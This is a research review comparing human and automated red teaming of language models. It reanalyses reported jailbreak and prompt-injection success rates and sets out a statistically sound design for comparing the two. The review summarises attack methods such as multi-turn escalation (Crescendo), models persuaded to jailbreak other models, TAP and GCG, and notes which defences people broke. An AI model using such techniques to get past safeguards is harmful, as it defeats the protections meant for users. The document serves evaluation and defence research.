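Nasr and colleagues write that competitors defeated every challenge, yet their tables show a human success rate of 0.0% for five combinations. Four involve GPT-5 on a travel task, at two reasoning settings, with and without a filter. The fifth is Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures with its claim of 100% success, but at least three explanations are possible.

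The first possible explanation is rounding. A rate below 0.05% prints as 0.0%, so a single success among more than 2,000 submissions would not show. Rounding may be an unlikely explanation for MELON. People made 69 successful attacks against it, and their average success rate across its six models was about 1%. If submissions were spread evenly, each model received about 1,100, and one success would print as 0.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed almost twice that many submissions for rounding to hide a success.

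The tables may also use the stricter scoring rule that competitors faced, which required the user's task to succeed too. If so, a combination could have no successes in the tables and still count as broken in the main comparison.

Finally, the 100% may not cover these combinations. It applies to the 29 scenarios that the search also attacked, but the tables list 60 combinations. The paper reports only 40 challenges in the whole competition, so some challenges must include more than one combination. Competitors could have "defeated" such a challenge by breaking one model but not another.

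The group would still lead despite the discrepancy. Even if all five combinations were among the 29 scenarios and nobody had broken any of them, people would have broken 24 of the 29, or 83%. But readers would need the number of submissions and successes for each scenario to confirm the 100% figure.

### When people had several turns and programs had one

In a 2024 Scale AI study by Li and colleagues, people had an even bigger lead against some defences. Professional red teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, using 240 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. The first person had up to 30 minutes per request. If that person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. The human success rates therefore combine the work of up to three people per request.

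| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0%, in its developers' own tests | 0%, in the same tests |

Pooling also raised the programs' success rate. Against DERTA, the rate was 35.0% for the best single attack and 68.3% for all six combined.

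The larger mismatch was the number of turns. People could steer the model gradually over a conversation or try again after a refusal, while each automated attack had only one turn. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn. If that share was the same for every defence, counting only single-turn successes would cut the human rates to about 4% for RR, 6% for LAT and 7% for DERTA. The six automated attacks together would then have higher success rates against all three. This recount is unfair to people, who had no reason to finish in one turn, but it shows how much of their lead depended on having more than one.

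Other differences favoured the programs. Two of the six could use the model's internal workings, which people couldn't see. Every success needed approval from one person and a model, but a human success also needed approval from a second person.

Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is better than automated red teaming. They aimed to show that defences which resisted automated single-turn attacks could still be broken through a multi-turn conversation. They were interested in Crescendo, an automated attack that also escalates over several turns, but its code wasn't available at the time.

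### What multi-turn programs have done since

*MultiBreak* (2026) finds that automated attacks also expose more weaknesses over multiple turns than in a single turn, when both use the same kinds of harmful intent.

Scale AI's *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that were persuaded to attack other models. The attacker planned an approach, held a multi-turn conversation with the target, studied what went wrong and tried again, changing strategy once it had used up its attempts with the current one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the attacker, succeeded on 97.5% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, which Scale AI considered as good as its expert human red teamers.

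Human skill contributed to that score, because an experienced red teamer wrote the conversation that persuaded the models to help and people supplied some of the strategies. The tie also doesn't establish that the attackers are equally good, since two attackers can both score close to 100% even if one would do much better against a tougher model. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of these automated attackers succeeded 60.5% of the time.

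*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites Kritz and colleagues for the general statement that the most capable language-model attackers perform on par with experienced human red teamers, but it omits the qualification about the target.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models attack nine target models in ten-turn conversations. Their headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of 70 harmful requests drew the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the four attackers combined got that score on two requests, or 2.86%. They argue that a single model can now do what once took teams of skilled red teamers, but they didn't test a human group for comparison.

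Published success rates for multi-turn programs also depend heavily on the settings used. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, reran five methods on 159 HarmBench requests. They first used each method's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges, then allowed at most ten and counted a success only if three judges agreed. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate fell from 74.2% to 67.3%, but its rank rose from fourth to first. FITD's rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, mostly because of the stricter judging.

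Suppose an earlier study had found that people succeeded on 70% of these requests. Four of the five methods would beat that figure at their original settings, but none would at the stricter ones. The stricter judging might lower the human rate too, but researchers who copy a human figure from another paper can't rescore it.

### Human and automated attackers in 2026

Some newer studies use both human and automated attackers without trying to find out which is better. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They paid seven experienced red teamers about $20,000 for 144 hours of work, and also ran two automated attackers. For their main results, they pooled the human and automated attacks, replayed each one on all six models, and counted a task as broken if any attack worked. On GPT-5.4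 Mini, the pooled success rate fell from 83.3% to 31.0% with the defence on.

Pooling is appropriate for testing a defence, which was the purpose of the studies by Nasr and colleagues and Li and colleagues. The pooled human results are misleading when readers treat them as measurements of how good people are at attacking.

A tie can also be uninformative because neither side made much effort. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that hand-written attacks failed in all 20 tests on each model, and that an automated search also scored 0%. The search was limited to five queries for each combination of task and attack template, and to $25 in total. Zero successes in 20 tests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and the paper says its result covers only the cheapest and most accessible attacker of this kind.

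The main comparisons differ on almost everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Automated attacker | Target | People | Budget | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Six single-turn attacks | Llama 3 8B with defences | Professionals, up to three per request | 30 minutes per person; default settings for programs | Requests broken by anyone, or by any attack | People 52–88%, programs 8–68%, on three defences |
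| Mulla and colleagues, 2025 | Users' own scripts | 30 challenges, mostly on old models | Platform users | Users' choice | Pairs of user and challenge | Automated 69.5%, manual 47.6% |
| Kritz and colleagues, 2025 | Multi-turn language models | GPT-4o | Expert red teamers | Program repeats until its strategies run out | Requests broken | Program 97.5%, described as matching people |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025, group | Search guided by a language model | AgentDojo agents with defences | Competition entrants | 800 queries for the search; entrants' choice | Scenarios broken by anyone | People 100%, search 69% |
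| Nasr and colleagues, 2025, individual | The same search | The same agents | Best of three entrants | The same | Scenarios broken by one person | Person 75%, search 69% |
| ARTEMIS study, 2026 | Agents built on 2025 models | University network | Ten professionals | Ten hours | Points for findings | ARTEMIS second, behind one person |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-Red | Agents running GPT-5.1 | Arena entrants, probably through archived attacks | Undisclosed | Unclear; probably single attacks for people | GPT-Red 84%, people 13% |
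| Zhang and colleagues (*Render Before Reading*), 2026 | A trained attacker and an agentic search | Six models, with and without a defence | Seven paid experts | 144 hours for people | Tasks broken by any attacker | One pooled rate for both sides |

### Disagreements that come from counting

The sharpest apparent contradiction is between Nasr and colleagues, who report success rates of 100% for people and 69% for automated attacks, and OpenAI, which reports 13% for people and 84% for GPT-Red. The automated rates differ by only 15 points, while the human rates differ by 87. The human rates almost certainly measure different things, since the 100% is a pooled rate and the 13% is probably an average over single attacks.

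Most of the disagreement disappears when the rates are measured in the same units. Single human submissions in Nasr and colleagues' competition had a median success rate of 3.6%, lower than OpenAI's 13%. As a group, Arena entrants broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of scenarios, and possibly many more. These results come from different models and tasks, so they needn't agree, but they don't suggest that human attackers were far more skilled in one competition than in the other.

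The Crucible result doesn't settle the argument either way, because its automated attackers were people using scripts.

To check for a counting problem, one can recalculate the result from the same records using a different unit. In Nasr and colleagues' study, changing the unit from the group to an individual cuts a lead of nine scenarios to about two, or reverses it. ARTEMIS, by contrast, stays second or third under several ways of scoring its findings. A result that passes this check could still be wrong for other reasons, such as unequal information or an unreliable judge.

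### Disagreements that are real

Studies also disagree because automated attackers have improved, so better counting wouldn't make all the results agree. The best evidence of this improvement is GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 on the same target, which doesn't depend on the uncertain human figure. The programs that lost to people in 2024 were much simpler, so their defeat is little evidence of what GPT-Red can do.

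Success rates also differ greatly between automated attacks from the same period. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares two older methods on the small model Qwen3-4B. TAP, which uses a language model to explore and discard attack ideas, succeeded 45.2% of the time. GCG, which uses the target's internal calculations to refine a string of text, succeeded 24.1% of the time. A human team with a 35% success rate would outperform GCG but not TAP.

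Developers are also trying to get strong results without GPT-Red's training costs. *Agent Against Agent* introduces PIMiner, which is meant to close the gap between search-based and trained attackers, and tests it on the Arena's scenarios and AgentDojo. A claim about "automated red teaming" therefore needs to include the program's name and date.

The task affects human and automated attackers differently. Jailbreaks often let the attacker respond to what the model says, which suited Li and colleagues' red teamers. In the prompt injection studies, an attacker usually plants one piece of text and has to start again if it fails. People can still learn between attempts, but they can't steer the target through a conversation. The red teamers' lead over single-turn programs in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how well people would do at prompt injection.

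Some defences also stop automated attacks better than they stop people. CYGNET looked tougher than RR in automated tests, but Li and colleagues' human red teamers broke it more often (70.4% against 51.7% for RR). Automated attacks were also less effective than people on some categories of request, such as harassment. A different mix of defences or requests could therefore change the human lead even with the same attackers.

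Targets also vary widely in difficulty. In the *Render Before Reading* tests, all the human and automated attacks combined broke 100% of tasks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite without the image defence, but only 14.3% on Claude Opus 4.7. Any two competent attackers might get similar scores on either model, near the top on the first and near the bottom on the second, so differences in skill are easiest to see on targets of moderate difficulty.

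Finally, the best attacker may differ between a study that measures only success and one that also measures variety, as *AutoPI* (2026) does. In the 400-run study of AI attackers, Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into the system in 85% of runs and GPT-4o Mini in 56%, but GPT-4o Mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A company that wants to confirm a known weakness would prefer Gemini Flash-Lite, while one looking for unknown weaknesses might prefer GPT-4o Mini. Human and automated red teamers can differ in the same way.

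## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

A study planned around one claim could avoid many of these disagreements. Suppose a company wants to know whether an automated attacker could replace the professionals who test its email assistant for prompt injection. The claim to test is that one run of the automated attacker breaks more scenarios than one professional does when both get 30 minutes per scenario.

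The researchers recruit 48 testers who have passed the same screening task. Half work unaided, and half use the program as a tool. The program also works alone, in 24 runs. Everyone attacks the same 30 scenarios, which neither the testers nor the program's developers have seen. In each run, the program works through all 30 scenarios and may keep notes, as a person would, but it carries nothing over from one run to the next. At $60 an hour, each group of testers costs $21,600. The program's runs cost $2,160 in total, at an assumed $3 per scenario in each run.

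### Assigning testers and freezing the target

With only 48 people, assigning testers by coin toss could easily put most of the strong ones in one group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for studies of how AI affects human performance, advises measuring expertise and experience with AI first, then randomising among similar people. The researchers could rank testers by screening score, pair those with adjacent scores and use software to pick at random which member of each pair works unaided. Giving every tester and every run the scenarios in a random order spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across the scenarios.

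The target model has to stay the same throughout the comparison. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of what AI adds to human performance. One said that a model had started refusing more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the human testers finished before such an update and the automated program ran after it, the program would have faced a harder target.

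The safest model to test is a downloaded one or a version guaranteed not to change, with its filters and instructions also fixed. Researchers can alternate testers' sessions with the program's runs so that any change they miss affects human and automated results about equally. Replaying a few old attacks many times each day would reveal some changes.

Human testers and the automated program also need to reach the target in the same way. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that a model's results through an API (the connection that software uses) may not hold for the chatbot built on it. Testers can still use a chat window, provided it sends their messages to the same frozen system that the program attacks.

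### Why 720 results are not 720 independent tests

If 24 testers each attempt 30 scenarios, the study produces 720 results, but these are not independent. A strong tester will succeed on many scenarios, and many testers will succeed on an easy scenario. To generalise to new testers and scenarios, the analysis must treat both the 24 testers and the 30 scenarios as samples. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) makes the same point about people and test items in psychology experiments.

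For each scenario, the researchers subtract the share of unaided testers who broke it from the share of runs that did. The average of these 30 differences is the program's lead. Its standard error (SE), which measures how much the lead would vary if the study were repeated with other people and scenarios, is approximately

SE² = σ_P²/n + σ_S²/m + σ_E²/N_H + σ_E²/N_A

Here n is the number of testers, m is the number of scenarios, and N_H and N_A are the numbers of human and automated results. σ_P is the standard deviation of the testers' true success rates, σ_S is the standard deviation of the true lead across scenarios, and σ_E² is the variance due to chance in single results. The formula assumes that the program's runs are about equally good overall.

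Suppose that σ_P is 0.10, σ_S is 0.20 and σ_E² is 0.15. Then

SE = √(0.00042 + 0.00133 + 0.00021 + 0.00021) = 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points. If the testers' skill varies more widely, with a σ_P of 0.25, the standard error is 6.6 points. Treating all the results as independent would give only 2.6 points, which is roughly 45% to 60% too small. Real studies make errors of this size. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

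### How many testers and scenarios

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of about 2.8 standard errors, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With 24 automated runs throughout, the smallest leads that different designs could reliably detect are:

| Design | Hours of unaided testing | Skill varies little (σ_P = 0.10) | Skill varies widely (σ_P = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
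| 24 testers, 30 scenarios each | 360 | 13.0 points | 18.5 points |
| 48 testers, 15 of the 30 scenarios each | 360 | 12.4 points | 15.5 points |
| 48 testers, 30 scenarios each | 720 | 12.1 points | 15.2 points |
| 24 testers, 60 scenarios each | 720 | 10.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Unlimited testers and runs, 30 scenarios | Unlimited | 10.2 points | 10.2 points |

When skill varies widely, the study would need 108 testers instead of 24 to get back to 13 points. Using a stricter screening task to narrow the spread in skill would cost less than adding testers, but the results would then apply only to people who could pass the task.

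Having 48 testers attack half the scenarios each is better than having 24 attack them all, because the study samples twice as many people for the same number of hours. However, each extra person costs money to find, screen and train. *Power contours* (2019) describes a calculator that includes a recruitment cost when it searches for the cheapest combination of people and trials.

Adding testers can't make up for having too few scenarios. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024) analyses an online language experiment in which a study with 20 test items would have had less than a 60% chance of detecting one of the effects, even with 96 participants. Researchers who can't write more scenarios can limit their claim to the 30 they have. The σ_S term then disappears, and 24 testers of similar skill are enough to detect a lead of 8 points.

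Formulas like this one can work well. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) derives one for a related design and checks it by simulation on a study with 25 items. The formula predicted 90% power, and the simulated studies had 88% to 90%. Simulation is safer when the groups are small or nearly everyone succeeds. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods.

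Having too few human experts can make a comparison unreliable even when its other conditions are carefully matched. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gave three human experts and several automated methods the same query budget and scoring rules. But if experts' success rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average of three experts has a margin of error of at least 28 points.

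### From raw results to an interval

Suppose the study produces these results:

| Number of scenarios | Unaided testers who broke each one | Automated runs that broke each one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| 8 | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| 6 | 6 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| 5 | 3 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 3 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The average tester broke 37% of the scenarios and the average run broke 54%, so the program leads by 17 points. To find the margin of error, a computer builds thousands of imaginary repeats of the study:

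1. It draws 24 testers at random from the 24, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. It draws 24 automated runs and 30 scenarios in the same way.
3. It recalculates the program's lead from the results for those testers, runs and scenarios.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated leads. If the testers' skill varied widely, the interval would run from about 3 to 30 points. This method counts some of the chance variation more than once, which makes the interval slightly too wide, but the width is much closer to correct than if all 720 results were treated as independent. The method also works for the median tester, whose result belongs in the report too.

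When the computer draws a scenario, it keeps that scenario's human and automated results together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of pairing for comparing models. If each side had attacked a different set of 30 scenarios with the same spread of results, the interval would have been about 40 points wide and included zero, because one side might have been given easier scenarios.

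The choice of analysis can change how convincing a result looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI reviews of scientific papers with human ones. On one measure of correctness, averaging by paper gave a p-value of 0.046, which is borderline, while modeling the individual review comments gave one below 0.001. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. Both analyses are defensible, so researchers should choose the main one before they see the data.

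They also have to decide how strong the evidence must be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives set bad precedents. By that standard, the 17-point lead is only suggestive.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) worry more about missing a real danger, so in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* they keep the usual significance threshold but want at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Their standard and the stricter threshold each raise the smallest detectable lead by about 30%. The stricter threshold suits a claim that the program can replace people, and theirs suits a test of whether it is dangerous.

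A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that people and the program are equally good. To show that, researchers can choose a margin in advance, such as 10 points either way, and test whether the true difference lies inside it. Even if the two were exactly equal and skill varied little, a study with 24 testers, 24 runs and 30 scenarios would pass this test only about 39% of the time.

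### Pooling equal numbers

The same results also show how groups compare. If c of the n testers broke a scenario, the chance that a random group of k testers includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Averaging this over the scenarios gives the expected pooled rate for groups of k, and the same formula works for automated runs.

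| Group size (k) | People | Automated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 54% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 6 | 80% | 71% |
| 12 | 88% | 73% |
| 24 | 90% | 73% |

One run beats one person, three runs tie with three people, and six people beat six runs. The program's runs mostly break the same scenarios, while different people break different ones. Reporting only the first row would make the program look better, and reporting only the last would make people look better. Nasr and colleagues compared hundreds of people with a single run of their search, so their result can't show at what number people and runs would tie. The last row is the least reliable because only one group of 24 is possible.

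Plotting the same rates against cost changes the result. A tester costs $30 per scenario and a run costs $3, so $30 buys either one tester, who breaks 37% of scenarios, or ten runs, which break 73%. Five testers cost $150 per scenario and break 76%, slightly more than all 24 runs, which cost $72. The comparison at $150 is incomplete because $150 would buy 50 runs and the study has only 24. Adding the other 26 for all 30 scenarios would cost $2,340, far less than adding testers.

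### Giving people the automated tool

Only the 24 testers who use the program can show whether people would add anything once the company has it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the same three groups for measuring how much AI helps people cause harm, and suggest two ratios:

uplift = H+AI / H

synergy = H+AI / max(H, AI)

H, AI and H+AI are the success rates of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Suppose that, on average, a tester alone breaks 37% of the scenarios, a run of the program alone breaks 54%, and a tester using the program breaks 62%. The uplift is 62/37, or 1.7, so the program helps people a lot. The synergy is 62/54, or 1.15, so testers using the program do better than either a person or a run of the program alone.

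The synergy ratio can still mislead a company that is deciding whether to pay for testers or for more automated runs. A tester with the tool costs about $33 per scenario, if each session uses as much computing as one automated run. The same money buys 11 automated runs, which together break 73% of the scenarios. The company should buy more runs unless the testers break scenarios that the program keeps missing. The results for each scenario would show whether they do, since eight of the 30 scenarios were not broken by any automated run.

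Testers who are new to the tool may use it badly, so everyone assigned to use it needs the same training. Their interface should otherwise match the one the unaided testers use. The main analysis should count testers in the group they were assigned to, even if some ignored the tool, because leaving those people out could remove the testers who thought they could do better without it.

Keeping the other group unaided may be harder. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong forum post, says that people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. It quotes METR as finding that some software developers decline to take part for this reason. Researchers should ask participants to consent to either group before assigning them, and report who drops out afterwards. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest lending participants restricted laptops and letting them admit at the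 end, without losing pay, that they used AI.

The study had 24 people in each group, which is too few to show much about who benefits most from the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a much smaller randomised study, in which five people tried to reproduce 20 scientific papers with and without an AI agent. The agent saved time overall, but the sample was too small to show whether it helped in every field. The participants were co-authors of the study, so their expectations may have affected the result.

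### What to register beforehand

Before testing starts, the researchers should lodge a dated plan that they can't quietly change. It should contain:

- the claim, the main success rate and the smallest lead that would matter;
- the numbers of testers, runs and scenarios, and when testing will stop;
- the rules for skipped scenarios, refusals, technical failures and dropouts;
- the judge, the success criterion and the plan for checking the judge's errors;
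- the main analysis, preferably as working code;
- the result that would count against the claim.

Researchers can still depart from the plan if something goes wrong, but they should report each change and the reason for it. Analyses they think of later belong under a separate heading.

Three groups allow three pairwise comparisons, and testing all of them raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction, Holm's method, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, so they advise publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

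A public study plan could reveal the scenarios or help attackers. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that the US and UK governments' AI institutes host a secure registry. Independent reviewers would check each plan before data collection, and only approved people could read it.

### What to publish

The most detailed reporting standard that covers human baselines is *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It leaves out red teaming, but most of its questions carry over. Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller standard. For a human baseline, developers must at least report how long people were allowed and what resources they had. For full credit, they must also report how long people actually took and what motivated them to do well. A red teaming study needs matching details about the program:

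| | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Number, qualifications, recruitment, screening and dropouts | Name, version, and any training on the target or similar models |
| Time | Allowed and used | Allowed and used, including parallel computing |
| Resources | Software, web access, AI tools and information about the target | Tools, memory and information about the target |
| Money | Pay, bonuses and total cost | Cost per run, development and supervision |
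| Judging | Error rates in a blind sample of this group's successes and failures | The same, reported separately |
| Results | Every person's result on every scenario | Every run's result on every scenario |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that treat people and scenarios as samples | Intervals that treat runs and scenarios as samples |

Companies have often left out such details even for ordinary tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, but no report met the other seven. For example, none stated what result would have disproved its conclusions.

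The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest. But on one test, the experts had answered a harder version than the model had. Adding a human baseline afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for planning the comparison in advance.

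Evaluation reporting still has large gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published benchmark results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to check a score against. Reporting is no better in studies involving people. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks, of which four gave no sample size and only one released its data.

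*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a template for the main finding that includes the population, effect, comparison and period. For the invented study, the finding might read: "On 30 new scenarios, against one fixed version of the email assistant, the percentage of scenarios broken was 17 points higher for a run of the program than for a screened professional working for 30 minutes without AI (95% interval 3 to 30)." The template ends with a statement that any wider claim needs more evidence.

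### Sharing logs without sharing attacks

Readers can check almost every calculation in the study without seeing the attacks themselves. A public log could have one row per attempt, giving a code for the tester or run, a code for the scenario, the attempt number, time, cost, verdict and a broad label for the strategy. This is enough to recalculate the success rates, intervals and pooled curves. Colleagues might recognise one of the 24 professionals, so the log should give each tester's experience as a range and leave out employers.

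Readers can't tell from the public log whether the verdicts were right, so someone outside the team has to read the attacks. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees favour tiered access, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. The full texts could go to a government institute and to the target's developer, under an agreement not to use them to train models until the scenarios have been retired. STREAM's solution for sensitive details is to show them to an independent party and publish that party's statement. In it, the reviewers should describe what they checked, such as 200 verdicts from each group, and how many verdicts they would have changed.

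The researchers can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later receives the log can use the code to confirm that the file is the original.

### When the target changes every month

A company may replace the target model before a study with human participants is finished. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, experiments and analysis can take weeks to months. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that reviewers ask for results on a newer model as if rerunning the study were easy, when researchers would have to recruit new participants.

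One option is a small panel that meets regularly. The LessWrong post proposes a set of about 50 tasks, refreshed every few months, and estimates that testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000. For red teaming, eight testers could each spend 30 minutes attacking each of ten new scenarios every month. That would take 40 hours in total and cost $2,400 in pay.

After one month, with 24 automated runs and the same σ_S and σ_E² as in the main study, the margin of error on the program's lead over those eight people would be about 16 points. After six months and 60 scenarios it would fall to about 6 points, although the lead would then be an average over six versions of the target. If skill varies widely, the margin on the program's lead over professionals in general would still be about 18 points, because eight people are a small sample however often they meet. The regulars would also get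 to know the company's assistant unusually well, so a few of them should rotate out each year.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting human results from cheaper benchmark scores, then running human trials as spot checks or when a prediction crosses a danger threshold. In red teaming, the prediction could fail after a company trains its assistant against the automated program's attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. The human panel should therefore test every version trained this way.

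If even a panel is too expensive, the company can make a narrower claim. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that studies should aim to understand how people and AI work together, and that there is no objectively optimal study size, though larger studies are better, all else being equal. Watching three testers closely for a day could show that people find a kind of attack the program never tries. The company could then keep a tester for that kind of attack, without claiming to know whether people or the program are better overall.
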